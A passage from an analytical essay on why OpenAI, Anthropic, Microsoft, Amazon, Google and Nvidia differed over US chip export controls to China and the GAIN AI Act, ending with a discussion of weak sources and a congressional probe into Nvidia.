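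Political caution explains OpenAI's move better than loyalty to the president does. The White House had opposed the bills that summer, and at the end of November Republicans in Congress still expected Trump to pressure them over the legislation, according to Talking Points Memo. OpenAI was nonetheless moving towards what looked like a winning majority, possibly a veto-proof one, as a cautious company would even with the president on the other side.

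Politico's article may also have prompted OpenAI's statement of support. Three weeks earlier, it had embarrassed OpenAI in front of the congressional staff whose help the company would need on other bills, and supporting the bill was an easy way to repair relations with them.

OpenAI may still think that export controls on China are useful but not worth fighting for. That would be a reasonable view and would produce much the same behaviour. Anthropic evidently thinks the controls are worth fighting for. The two companies have such similar businesses that this difference is hard to explain unless their leaders differ in how much they care about the issue.

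### Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act because it served their business interests, even though the White House and Nvidia, one of their main suppliers, opposed it.

Politics may explain why Amazon reportedly gave its support only in private. Tech companies had been trying to win Trump's favor with record spending, White House visits and frequent flattery, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026). A company that wanted his favor would prefer to disagree with him in private.

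Google's position is the hardest to explain, because it took no clear stance on the H20 or the H200. It competes with Chinese labs and owns part of Anthropic. It also trains its models on its own chips, so it needs Nvidia less than OpenAI does. If fear of Nvidia kept companies quiet, Google should have been one of the loudest supporters of controls. It may have stayed quiet because it had other business with the government, including two antitrust cases that could affect its search and advertising. It could also count on Anthropic to argue for controls, much as AMD could count on Huang to argue against them. Or it may have had no strong view, which is common in large companies.

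### What is missing

Seven companies are too few to show which of the three explanations is right, especially since the explanations overlap. Every company here had more than one motive, and some motives create others. Huang has spent three decades building a platform that gains value with each new developer, so he probably also believes that attracting more developers to it is good for America. Amodei co-founded Anthropic because he believed that powerful AI was coming soon, and the company's value now depends on his being right. Each man's beliefs and business interests have developed together for years, and he might not be able to separate them himself.

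The most informative cases depend on the weakest sources. Reports of OpenAI's silence, Amazon's support for the GAIN AI Act and Teter's calls to officials come mainly from anonymous people. All of them may be telling the truth, but most would have had some reason to present events in a particular way.

Internal company and government documents would be much better evidence, and some may emerge. On 12 November 2026 the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, already calls Elizabeth Warren its chairman, and told Politico that she and several Republicans on the committee would "put the screws to these people". If Congress obtains what Nvidia's executives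 wrote to each other privately about Huawei, it will be much easier to say whether the executives believed their own claims about it.
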